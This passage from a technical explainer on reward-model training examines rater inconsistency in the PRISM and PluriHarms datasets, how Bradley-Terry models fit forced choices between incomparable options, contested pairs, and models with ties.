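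No consistency check can detect a rater who reads the question differently from everyone else. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the long answer A, while another takes it to mean comforting and always picks the kind answer B. Both pass all four checks, and the developer concludes that they disagree about values, when they have answered different questions. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or testing whether groups who otherwise judge alike differ on a particular item.

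### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these failures in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated each response with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

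Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to turn each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured the similarity of two prompts by how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction. They treated two ratings by the same person as a candidate pair if the similarity of the prompts was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a candidate pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

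| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM rate is hard to interpret. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold of 0.9. The average gap in the table fits this higher rate better. If four fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. But the 44 inconsistent pairs the researchers examined most closely differed by only 35 points on average.

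Neither rate measures only unstable preferences, because people may have been rating different responses to the same prompt. Every PRISM conversation opened with responses from up to four models, and a participant who found one response better than another should have scored them differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical and sorted them by hand.

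| Category | Pairs | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct explanation of geocaching rules, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

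These percentages cover only pairs that were already at least 15 points apart. A rater can also give the same careless answer twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

The categories also depend heavily on judgement. One of the main reasons Ghafouri and colleagues gave for calling something a non-attitude was that they couldn't think of a plausible preference about it. All 18 pairs involving greetings and other small talk ended up as non-attitudes, and they take this as some support for their scheme, but it largely follows from their method. One person who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 may have had no preference or may have been careless with the slider.

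The 44 pairs may not be repeats over time, either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together. If the model produced the same text twice, a participant would have scored identical responses at the same time, and might have marked one down for adding nothing new.

### When the wording changes

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to study how wording affects ratings. They found seven pairs of prompts that were similar enough to compare and judged three of them equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of the 281 comparisons for those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing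 automatic shutdown.

On average, people rated the second reactor prompt 15 points lower, so a model trained on these ratings would learn that it was the less harmful request. By contrast, two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app had average ratings of 48 and 49, although 22 per cent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled out.

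Whether the reactor prompts are equivalent depends on what the rater knows. To someone unfamiliar with reactors, maximising power output may sound like ordinary engineering. She could then consistently dislike dangerous requests and still rate the two prompts differently, because she doesn't realise the second one is dangerous.

The prompts in each of the other four pairs differed in substance, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one as more harmful. The headline rate of 35.7 per cent includes these pairs. The detailed counts imply that in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the two prompts in such a pair more than 15 points apart in the expected direction, as a careful rater should. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' own stricter classification, 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6 per cent, are strong inconsistencies.

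### Removing inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater and theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her ratings}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater rated prompts on the theme more alike than prompts in random sets of the same size. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of stable preferences. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the others.

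But this ratio doesn't compare repeated answers, and a discerning rater can do badly on it. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from nearly harmless to very harmful. One rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five 90. The second rater has no variance within the theme and gets a perfect ratio of 0, although she ignored the differences between the prompts. Li and colleagues chose prompts with a wide range of harm levels, so we should expect some variation within a theme. Raters who call everything on a sensitive theme very harmful would have low ratios and high averages, which could explain part of the 13-point difference.

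Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They compared draws from all raters with draws from only the more consistent half and draws from only the less consistent half. Using the more consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts, and using the less consistent half changed 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts, which is close to the two counts combined (28 out of 150). If they did combine them, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only 17 labels, or 11.3 per cent.

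The share would probably be smaller for everyday prompts, because Li and colleagues drew 64 per cent of theirs from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can easily change the majority. A changed label is also not necessarily a better one, since the dataset has no independent record of which prompts are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by screening raters on these traits.

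Both datasets contain ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices. A rater might score A at 87 and B at 70 on Monday, then A at 60 and B at 43 on Tuesday. Both scores fell by 27 points, but she preferred A each time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a scale is more demanding than choosing and adds noise to each person's answers. The inconsistency rates in these datasets therefore can't be applied directly to pairwise comparisons.

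Average ratings can also be more stable than individual raters' ratings. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had new people rate responses from PRISM. When they read the responses, their average scores differed from the original ones by 0.4 points, well within chance. When they heard the responses as audio, their scores averaged about 7 points higher than the original ones. A developer who needs only an average may be able to tolerate unstable raters, provided that the responses are always presented the same way.

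### Could a better noise model do the same job?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statistics already has tools for unreliable answers. A developer could extend the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter for each rater and terms for difficult items, then fit it to estimate how reliable each answer is.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions are possible but argue that different failures need different remedies. A non-attitude carries no information about a person's values, so the developer should drop it or give it little weight. A constructed preference may still be informative if the wording stays fixed. If the form confused people, the developer needs to fix it. A single measure of noise would hide these differences. They add that the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings, whereas errors in a standard noise model have no particular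 direction.

The point about direction is weaker than the argument about remedies, because a richer model can include a term for lenient raters, and the lean may partly come from how the ratio works. The 68 per cent example supports the argument about remedies. With only one or two answers per pair, a model can't distinguish coin tosses from a steady lean, however many parameters it has. Repeated questions provide the data a richer noise model would need, so the two approaches work best together.

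Even with repeated questions, a noise model may give wrong results for people with gaps in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that a fully rational person can look error-prone when forced to choose between options she can't compare. If she picks A one week and B the next because she can't rank them, the model will classify her as unreliable and may give less weight to her clear preferences too.

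### Checks on AI raters

A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier replies. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented the pairs in both orders.

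Larger models favoured one outcome more strongly and kept to it more often when the presentation changed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a form of emerging completeness, but say that the confidence measure alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or arranged at random. They found that fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were preference cycles in the largest models. If a model chose at random for each pair, 25 per cent of triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns run in a circle.

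Confident choices without cycles don't show that a model has preferences about the outcomes. A program that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would be perfectly confident and never produce a cycle. The rewording checks are better evidence against such a rule. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages and also varied the spelling, the phrasing and the labels of the options. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. The alphabetical program would fail this test because translating the descriptions changes their alphabetical order. But even when utilities are highly correlated across a whole list, two versions can rank close options in opposite orders.

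The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely chose a coin flip when the form allowed one. This is another reason not to equate decisiveness with completeness, because a model that seldom declines to choose will look decisive in a forced-choice test whether or not it has a preference. Dickerson and colleagues also cite Schröder and others, who found that small changes to a prompt can substantially change a model's answers, even when developers trained the model to imitate human judgements. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, AI raters' scores shifted with the presentation about as much as people's did, and were about 7 points higher for audio than for text.

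The order check bears most directly on completeness. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50-50 preference and makes their utility model better at predicting other choices.

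But incomparable options would also produce a 50-50 average, and a jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish them from a tie. A finer test would raise the amount by $100 at a time. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $5,000, it would have no single price for the car, and the averaging would have recorded a range of unranked pairs as ties.

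## Fitting a single score to forced answers

A developer then fits a reward model to the answers. Even a small example shows what can go wrong when some answers were forced.

### Three pairs and no exact fit

The rater from the headache example prefers A+ to A and can't rank either against B. A developer makes her choose between each pair many times. When B is one of the options, she chooses at random, so she picks A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time. She picks A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and picks A by mistake the rest of the time.

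Since score differences equal log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model, her answers require

$$r(A^+) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$
$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$
$$r(B) - r(A^+) = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

If we add the three left-hand sides, every score cancels and the total is 0. The right-hand sides add up to ln 9, so no scores can satisfy all three equations.

This is a numerical version of the small-improvement argument. A rater who considered A and B equally good would also split evenly between them, but she would then pick A+ over B 90 per cent of the time. Scores of 2.20, 0 and 0 for A+, A and B would fit her choices exactly. The equations conflict because improving A did not change how often it was chosen over B.

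Training returns scores anyway, and at the best fit each option's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number. Suppose the developer asks about each pair equally often. In a round of three questions, one per pair, A+ wins 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 times on average, B wins 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 time and A wins 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 times. The totals for A+ and A lie equally far from B's, so we can put B at 0, A+ at $s$ and A at $-s$. The condition for A+ is then

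$$\sigma(2s) + \sigma(s) = 1.4$$

At $s = 0.5$ the left side is 1.35, and at $s = 0.6$ it is 1.41. The solution is about 0.58, so the scores are 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A.

| Choice | Her answers | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model ranks the three answers strictly, with A+ first, B second and A last, but the rater has no such ranking. It also weakens the one preference she has, from 90 per cent to 76. B is in the middle because it won half its comparisons, and all those wins were arbitrary.

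The usual check on a reward model, how often it predicts the chosen answer, would not reveal the problem. Nobody can predict her choices involving B with more than 50 per cent accuracy, so the best possible overall accuracy is (90 + 50 + 50)/3, or 63 per cent. Every strict ranking with A+ above A, including the model's, achieves this.

The invented part of the ranking would still affect a chatbot trained on these scores. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the ideally trained chatbot would give A+ about three times as often as B, and B about three times as often as A.

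### When scores can fit exactly

The cancellation above is a case of a general rule about the comparison graph, in which the points are options and the links join pairs that were compared. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop in this graph. If such scores exist, they cancel around any loop. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can give one option a score of 0 and find the other scores by adding the log-odds along the links, because all routes to an option give it the same score.

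A connected graph with n points and m links has m − n + 1 independent loops. Comparing every pair among three options gives one loop, and comparing every pair among nine gives 36 − 9 + 1 = 28. A prompt with only two answers has no loop, so a separate score for each answer fits perfectly and no contradiction can show up.

Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a similar one doesn't help. Fang and colleagues describe a wide class of models based on score differences, all of which satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In our example, B beats A+ half the time and A+ beats A 90 per cent of the time, so B would have to beat A at least 90 per cent of the time, but it does so only half the time.

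When the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, the fit spreads the discrepancy over every link. Xing shows that for small log-odds the best scores are a least-squares fit to them, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. Here the discrepancy is 2.20, or 0.73 for each of the three links. Subtracting 0.73 from each link, going round the loop in one direction, leaves log-odds of 1.47 for A+ over A, and 0.73 each for A+ over B and B over A. These are consistent with scores of 0.73 for A+, 0 for B and −0.73 for A. The exact scores are closer together, at 0.58, 0 and −0.58, because log-odds of 2.20 are too large for the approximation to be accurate. The fit therefore puts A+ ahead of B and B ahead of A, although both comparisons were evenly split.

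### The ranking depends on which pairs come up

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what the usual training recovers when no scores fit. They split the average loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\text{share of comparisons}) \times D_{\text{KL}}(\text{actual} \,\|\, \text{predicted})$$

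The constant comes from the unpredictability of the answers, which no model can remove. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss on a pair from using the predicted probabilities instead of the actual ones. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' choices, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. If some Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, ideal training recovers the correct probabilities for all compared pairs, regardless of how often each pair comes up.

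The shares matter a great deal in the headache example. The rater behaves the same way in every row below, and only the developer's choice of questions changes.

| Questions asked | A+ over A | A+ over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Her actual choices) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| All pairs equally often | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| A+ and A ten times as often as the others | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Each pair with B ten times as often as A+ and A | 57% | 53% | 53% |
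| A+ and B never compared | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A and B never compared | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Asking more often about the pair she can rank makes the model's predictions more confident for the pairs she can't. The answers in the last two rows contain no loop, so the scores fit every recorded answer exactly. In one row, A and B get equal scores, and A+ scores far above both. In the other, A+ and B get equal scores, far above A's. A developer could not tell from either dataset that anything was wrong.

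A good fit can also come from how the dataset was built. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if the "chosen" and "rejected" answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Suppose a strong language model writes A+, B and A with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a weak one writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a developer labels every answer from the strong model as chosen without comparing the answers. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, with scores of ln 3 = 1.10 for A+, 0 for B and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for A.

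### Differences that are hard to see

A rater may split evenly between two answers because she hasn't noticed what separates them. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ as

$$\ell_{xy} = \eta_{xy} + \beta_{xy}\,\big(R^*(x) - R^*(y)\big)$$

$R^*$ is the value she would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta_{xy}$ measures how strongly the difference in value affects her choice (it is unrelated to the training penalty $\beta$ above). The term $\eta_{xy}$ is her default bias, for instance towards the first answer or a familiar layout. The formula is based on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. Xing treats the formula as a working assumption because the theory implies it exactly only under special conditions.

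If attention is the same for every pair and there are no leans, the formula only stretches the scale, so the scores still rank the answers correctly. They can fail to do so when some differences are easier to see than others. A+ and A are identical apart from one confusing sentence, so the rater can spot the difference at once, but to compare either with B she has to weigh two quite different texts. Suppose $R^*$ is 1.1 for A+ and 1 for A, and the attention multiplier is 22 for that pair and 0 for the pairs with B. The log-odds are then 2.2, 0 and 0, and she chooses as before. This time she has a complete ranking that she would reach with enough thought, but her answers contain no information about B's place in it.

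Xing therefore distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The formula assumes that $R^*$ exists, so it leaves out a third possibility, that the options are incomparable. An even split could arise in any of the three cases.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking that the raters got right. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales Xing considers, raters pick the best option over each of the others 60 per cent of the time. They pick the second-best over the worst 88 per cent of the time, because the gap between those two is easy to see. All three majorities are correct, so a developer could read the right order from them. But in a round of three comparisons, the best option wins 1.20 times on average and the second-best wins 1.28 times. The fit therefore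 ranks the second-best first, with a score of about 1.11, compared with 0.98 for the best and 0 for the worst.

Rater bias can make the scores wrong without worsening the fit. If raters always favour longer answers by an amount that depends only on length, the preference differences around each loop still add up to zero, and the scores include the bias. Suppose a short answer deserves 1.0 and a long one 0.6, but length adds 0.7 to the long one. The model scores them 1.0 and 1.3, which passes the loop test even though it ranks the worse answer higher.

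A larger dataset would not solve this. Xing shows that if the leans can take any value, every possible set of true values is compatible with the same choice probabilities. Even with no leans, low attention makes each judgement much less informative, because its information falls with the square of the multiplier. If attention is zero, no number of judgements is enough. Suppose a developer wants to pick the better of two answers with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. By Xing's formula, she needs at least 4 judgements if raters pick the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and at least 325 if they pick it 52.5 per cent of the time.

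Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an earlier experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, which a single choice gave almost none of. But in that task, larger differences were also easier to see. A hidden flaw in a medical answer makes a large difference that is hard to see. A rater might miss it and answer quickly, or puzzle over it and answer slowly, so response time would not clearly distinguish it from a near-tie.

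### A rater with two standards

Tossing a coin is only one way to settle a comparison between options that can't be ranked. Lemma 4 of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* covers a rater who weighs the options, but a little differently each time.

The lemma makes the following assumptions:

- She has exactly two utilities, such as thoroughness and ease of reading, and makes no mistakes about either.
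- When forced to choose, she gives the first utility a weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$, and picks the option with the higher total.
- She draws a new $w$ for each question from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is $t$, and a number $s$ sets how tightly the weights cluster around it.
- $s$ is large enough for a normal curve to approximate the distribution.

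Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which $x$ leads $y$ on the two utilities, with a minus sign if it trails. Then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,\lvert d_1 - d_2\rvert}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. The top of the fraction is $x$'s lead at her average weight, and the bottom acts as noise. An observer who assumes a single utility would see someone who makes errors, with more errors on some pairs than on others.

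We can apply this to the headache example, where A scores 8 for thoroughness and 3 for ease of reading, A+ scores 8 and 4, and B scores 4 and 8. Let $t = 0.5$ and $s = 25$, which makes $\tau = 0.1$. Her weight on thoroughness is then usually between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Pair | Lead on thoroughness | Lead on ease | Average lead | Noise | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |
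| A+ and B | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A and B | 4 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 29% |

She never picks A over A+, since no weight between 0 and 1 puts A ahead. The average lead in the third row is as large as in the first, but the noise is nine times greater and she reverses herself more than a quarter of the time. A standard reward model assumes the same noise for every pair, so it can't reproduce this pattern. Fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley-Terry model gives A+ a 62 per cent chance against B, although both total exactly 6 at her average weight. It gives B an 83 per cent chance against A, but she picks B only 71 per cent of the time.

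Her forced answers are more informative than the coin-tosser's. Improving A to A+ raises its share against B from 29 to 50 per cent, so a developer who knew the two utilities could work out $t$ from her choices. It is debatable whether $t$ represents what she values. The paper describes it as the weight she intends to use, but someone with an intended weight already has something close to a complete ranking and applies it unsteadily. If she is sure only that the weight should lie somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, 0.5 is just the midpoint of that range. The paper cites other ways of settling hard choices that also make a rational person look error-prone, and uses them to examine when an AI system would defer to her.

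### Pairs on which raters disagree

Developers seldom ask one person the same question many times, so an even split in real data usually means that different people chose differently. Each of them may have been quite sure of their choice.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how reward models score such contested pairs. The study used the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Setting aside cases in which the raters' preferences were all slight, raters disagreed about the winner on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. More than 75 per cent of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and the researchers attribute these disagreements more to taste than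 to error.

They then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, and tested them on 500 pairs not used in training. One of the HelpSteer2 models learned to predict the raters' combined score for each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair.

| Raters' votes | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
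| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. This slightly overstates the result for this model, whose gaps for the two kinds of contested pairs are 78 and 85 per cent of its gap for agreed pairs. Both are well above its gap for ties, and the larger is for the pairs that divided raters most strongly.

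The size of the gap also did not help identify contested pairs. The researchers measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller gap than a pair without such a conflict. Guessing would give 0.5, and the single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores did better.

Part of the reason is that developers often train on the majority vote. If four raters split three to one on a pair, it is recorded as a single win, just as if they had all agreed. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that the training target for that pair is then 100 per cent instead of 75, and a more capable model would only match the wrong target more closely. Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive in general. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance for the favoured answer fell from 79 to 67 per cent on agreed preferences and from 66 to 58 per cent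 on agreed ties. But Zhang and colleagues report that these models didn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones either.

Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge that could declare a tie named a winner for 74 per cent of contested pairs, 73 per cent of pairs with an agreed winner and 43 per cent of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57, 65 and 52 per cent. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

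Raters who disagree about a pair can produce the same choice data as raters who individually can't rank it. Suppose half the raters want an answer they can read quickly and always pick B over A or A+, while the other half want thoroughness and never pick B. Everyone picks A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. Each rater has a complete ranking, but the pooled choices are 90 per cent for A+ over A and 50 per cent for B against either one. These are the same percentages as in the first example, so the fitted scores are the same too.

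| What produced the even splits | Does each rater rank B against A? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| She can't rank them and tosses a coin | no | A larger improvement to A leaves the split unchanged |
| The difference is hard to see | yes, once she has seen it | More time or expert help moves the split |
| Raters disagree with each other | yes | Each rater gives the same answer when asked again |

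Detecting the contradiction takes many answers. With 20 answers for each of the three pairs, the standard error of the loop total is about 0.98, so the expected total of 2.20 is a little over two standard errors from zero. With 50 answers per pair, it is about 3.6 standard errors away. Few people would answer the same three questions 50 times each, so a developer would have to pool several raters, and a loop total far from zero could then reflect disagreement between them.

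### When forcing a choice does little harm

Forced answers are fairly safe when two options really are almost equal. A rater who considers A and B equal will choose each equally often, the model will learn nearly equal scores, and she will lose almost nothing whichever one the chatbot gives her. The same is true if she has a single scale but can't perceive small differences on it, because her errors will fall mostly on pairs where they matter little.

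Forcing an answer is also harmless when the comparison is clear. The rater in the headache example would pick A over C whether or not the form let her decline. But many clear comparisons in a dataset can still distort the predictions for unclear ones. In the earlier case, extra questions about A+ and A raised the predictions for B from 64 to 73 per cent.

The misfit can be small when votes are pooled over many people and questions. Xing tested the loop condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and treated the models as the items to rank. After dropping ties (31 per cent of the 57,477 votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. To measure the misfit, Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that circulates around loops. The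 circulating part made up 4.2 per cent of the total, measured in weighted squares. If some set of scores were correct, chance would produce about 2.5 per cent, and a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred.

No single score per model fits these votes exactly, but the best set of scores comes close. It adds 0.0034 bits of loss per vote, and part of that is sampling noise. In the three-answer example, the circulating share is a third and the extra loss is 0.07 bits, about twenty times as much. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence of circulation weakened ($p = 0.06$), and Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts could have caused the circulation. The Arena result is evidence that a single score can rank whole models by average popularity. It is much weaker evidence that one can rank individual answers, because a model's average win rate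 covers thousands of different questions, and hard trade-offs in opposite directions can cancel out.

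## Fitting models that can leave two options unranked

A reward model that gives each response one score has no separate outcome for an annotator's judgment of "tie" or "cannot compare". Developers who collect these judgments need a model that assigns each a probability. Statisticians have had such models for ties since the 1960s, but models for incomparable options are newer and harder to fit.

### Models with ties

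In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model with a number $\theta \geq 1$ that sets how readily a rater calls a tie. Write $\Delta$ for A's score minus B's. Their model gives

$$P(A) = \sigma(\Delta - \ln\theta), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\Delta - \ln\theta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties, and this is the Bradley-Terry model. With a larger $\theta$, A needs a bigger lead before the rater is likely to pick it. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the other two answers:

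$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}$$

The table uses $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 1$ so that both models give each of the three answers a one-in-three chance when the scores are equal.

| Gap in score | Rao and Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
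| 1 | 58%, 27%, 16% | 51%, 31%, 19% |
| 2 | 79%, 15%, 6% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 4 | 96%, 3%, 1% | 87%, 12%, 2% |

The choice of model matters if a developer discards the ties. The remaining answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same scores, under Davidson's model, but they exaggerate the differences between scores under Rao and Kupper's, where a gap of 1 looks like 1.31.

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the scores and is highest when the gap is zero. Entering "cannot compare" answers as ties therefore pushes the scores of those options together. In Davidson's model, a tie is the most likely answer whenever the gap is below $2\ln\nu$. The model can therefore predict that B ties with both A and A+ while ranking A+ above A, like the rater who can't notice small differences.

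The model can't fit the rater's judgments once there is a second improvement. Suppose A++ is clearly better than A+, which is clearly better than A, and the rater can't rank B against any of the three. The gap between A and A++ is then more than twice the threshold, so the model has to rank B against at least one of them.

### Scores learned from forced ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens when raters who would have called a tie have to choose. They assumed that Rao and Kupper's model describes the raters and that a rater who sees a tie picks either answer with equal probability. If a developer then fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the gap it learns for a pair is

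$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so forced ties shrink the gap without reversing it. When $\theta = 5$, raters call two equal answers tied two thirds of the time, and a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.30. The gap never shrinks by more than $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 for $\theta = 2$ and 0.96 for $\theta = 5$.

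The formula holds for each pair taken alone. Three answers spaced one point apart have true gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which the formula turns into 0.58, 0.58 and 1.30. The first two new gaps don't add up to the third, so no set of scores can match all three. Forced ties can therefore cause a small version of the loop problem even when every rater has a complete ranking.

In a simulation with known scores, the ordinary model's average error in the gap was larger than the tie model's by 0.021 for $\theta = 2$ and 0.035 for $\theta = 10$. Liu and colleagues also proposed a correction for datasets that contain only forced choices. During training, it solves the formula for the true gap and uses that gap in the loss. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, a language model with 160 million parameters predicted the chosen answer 60.4 per cent of the time with the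 correction ($\theta = 5$) and 53.3 per cent without it.

The gain probably does not come from undoing the shrinkage, because the procedure as stated appears to shrink the gap further. For example, if forced ties have shrunk a true gap of 2 to 1.30, the procedure replaces the model's gap of 1.30 with 2 before computing the loss. A gap of 2 predicts that raters will pick the better answer 88 per cent of the time, but they picked it only 79 per cent of the time, so training lowers the model's gap to about 0.78. Gentler training may have helped a small model for other reasons.

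A cleaner test used labelled ties. Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties, so they asked two language models whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as tied (about 0.5 per cent) and Qwen2 marked 3,553 (about 2.2 per cent). They then trained language models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either the tie model or the ordinary one. The tie model's advantage grew with the share of ties. When Llama 3 labelled the ties and Qwen2 judged the results, the tie model won more than half the contests whenever ties made up over 20 per cent of the data, a far larger share than in the original dataset.

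*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into direct preference optimization. According to Drago and colleagues, it showed that developers can add tied pairs to the training data without the loss of performance that such pairs cause in the standard method.

### A separate utility for each objective

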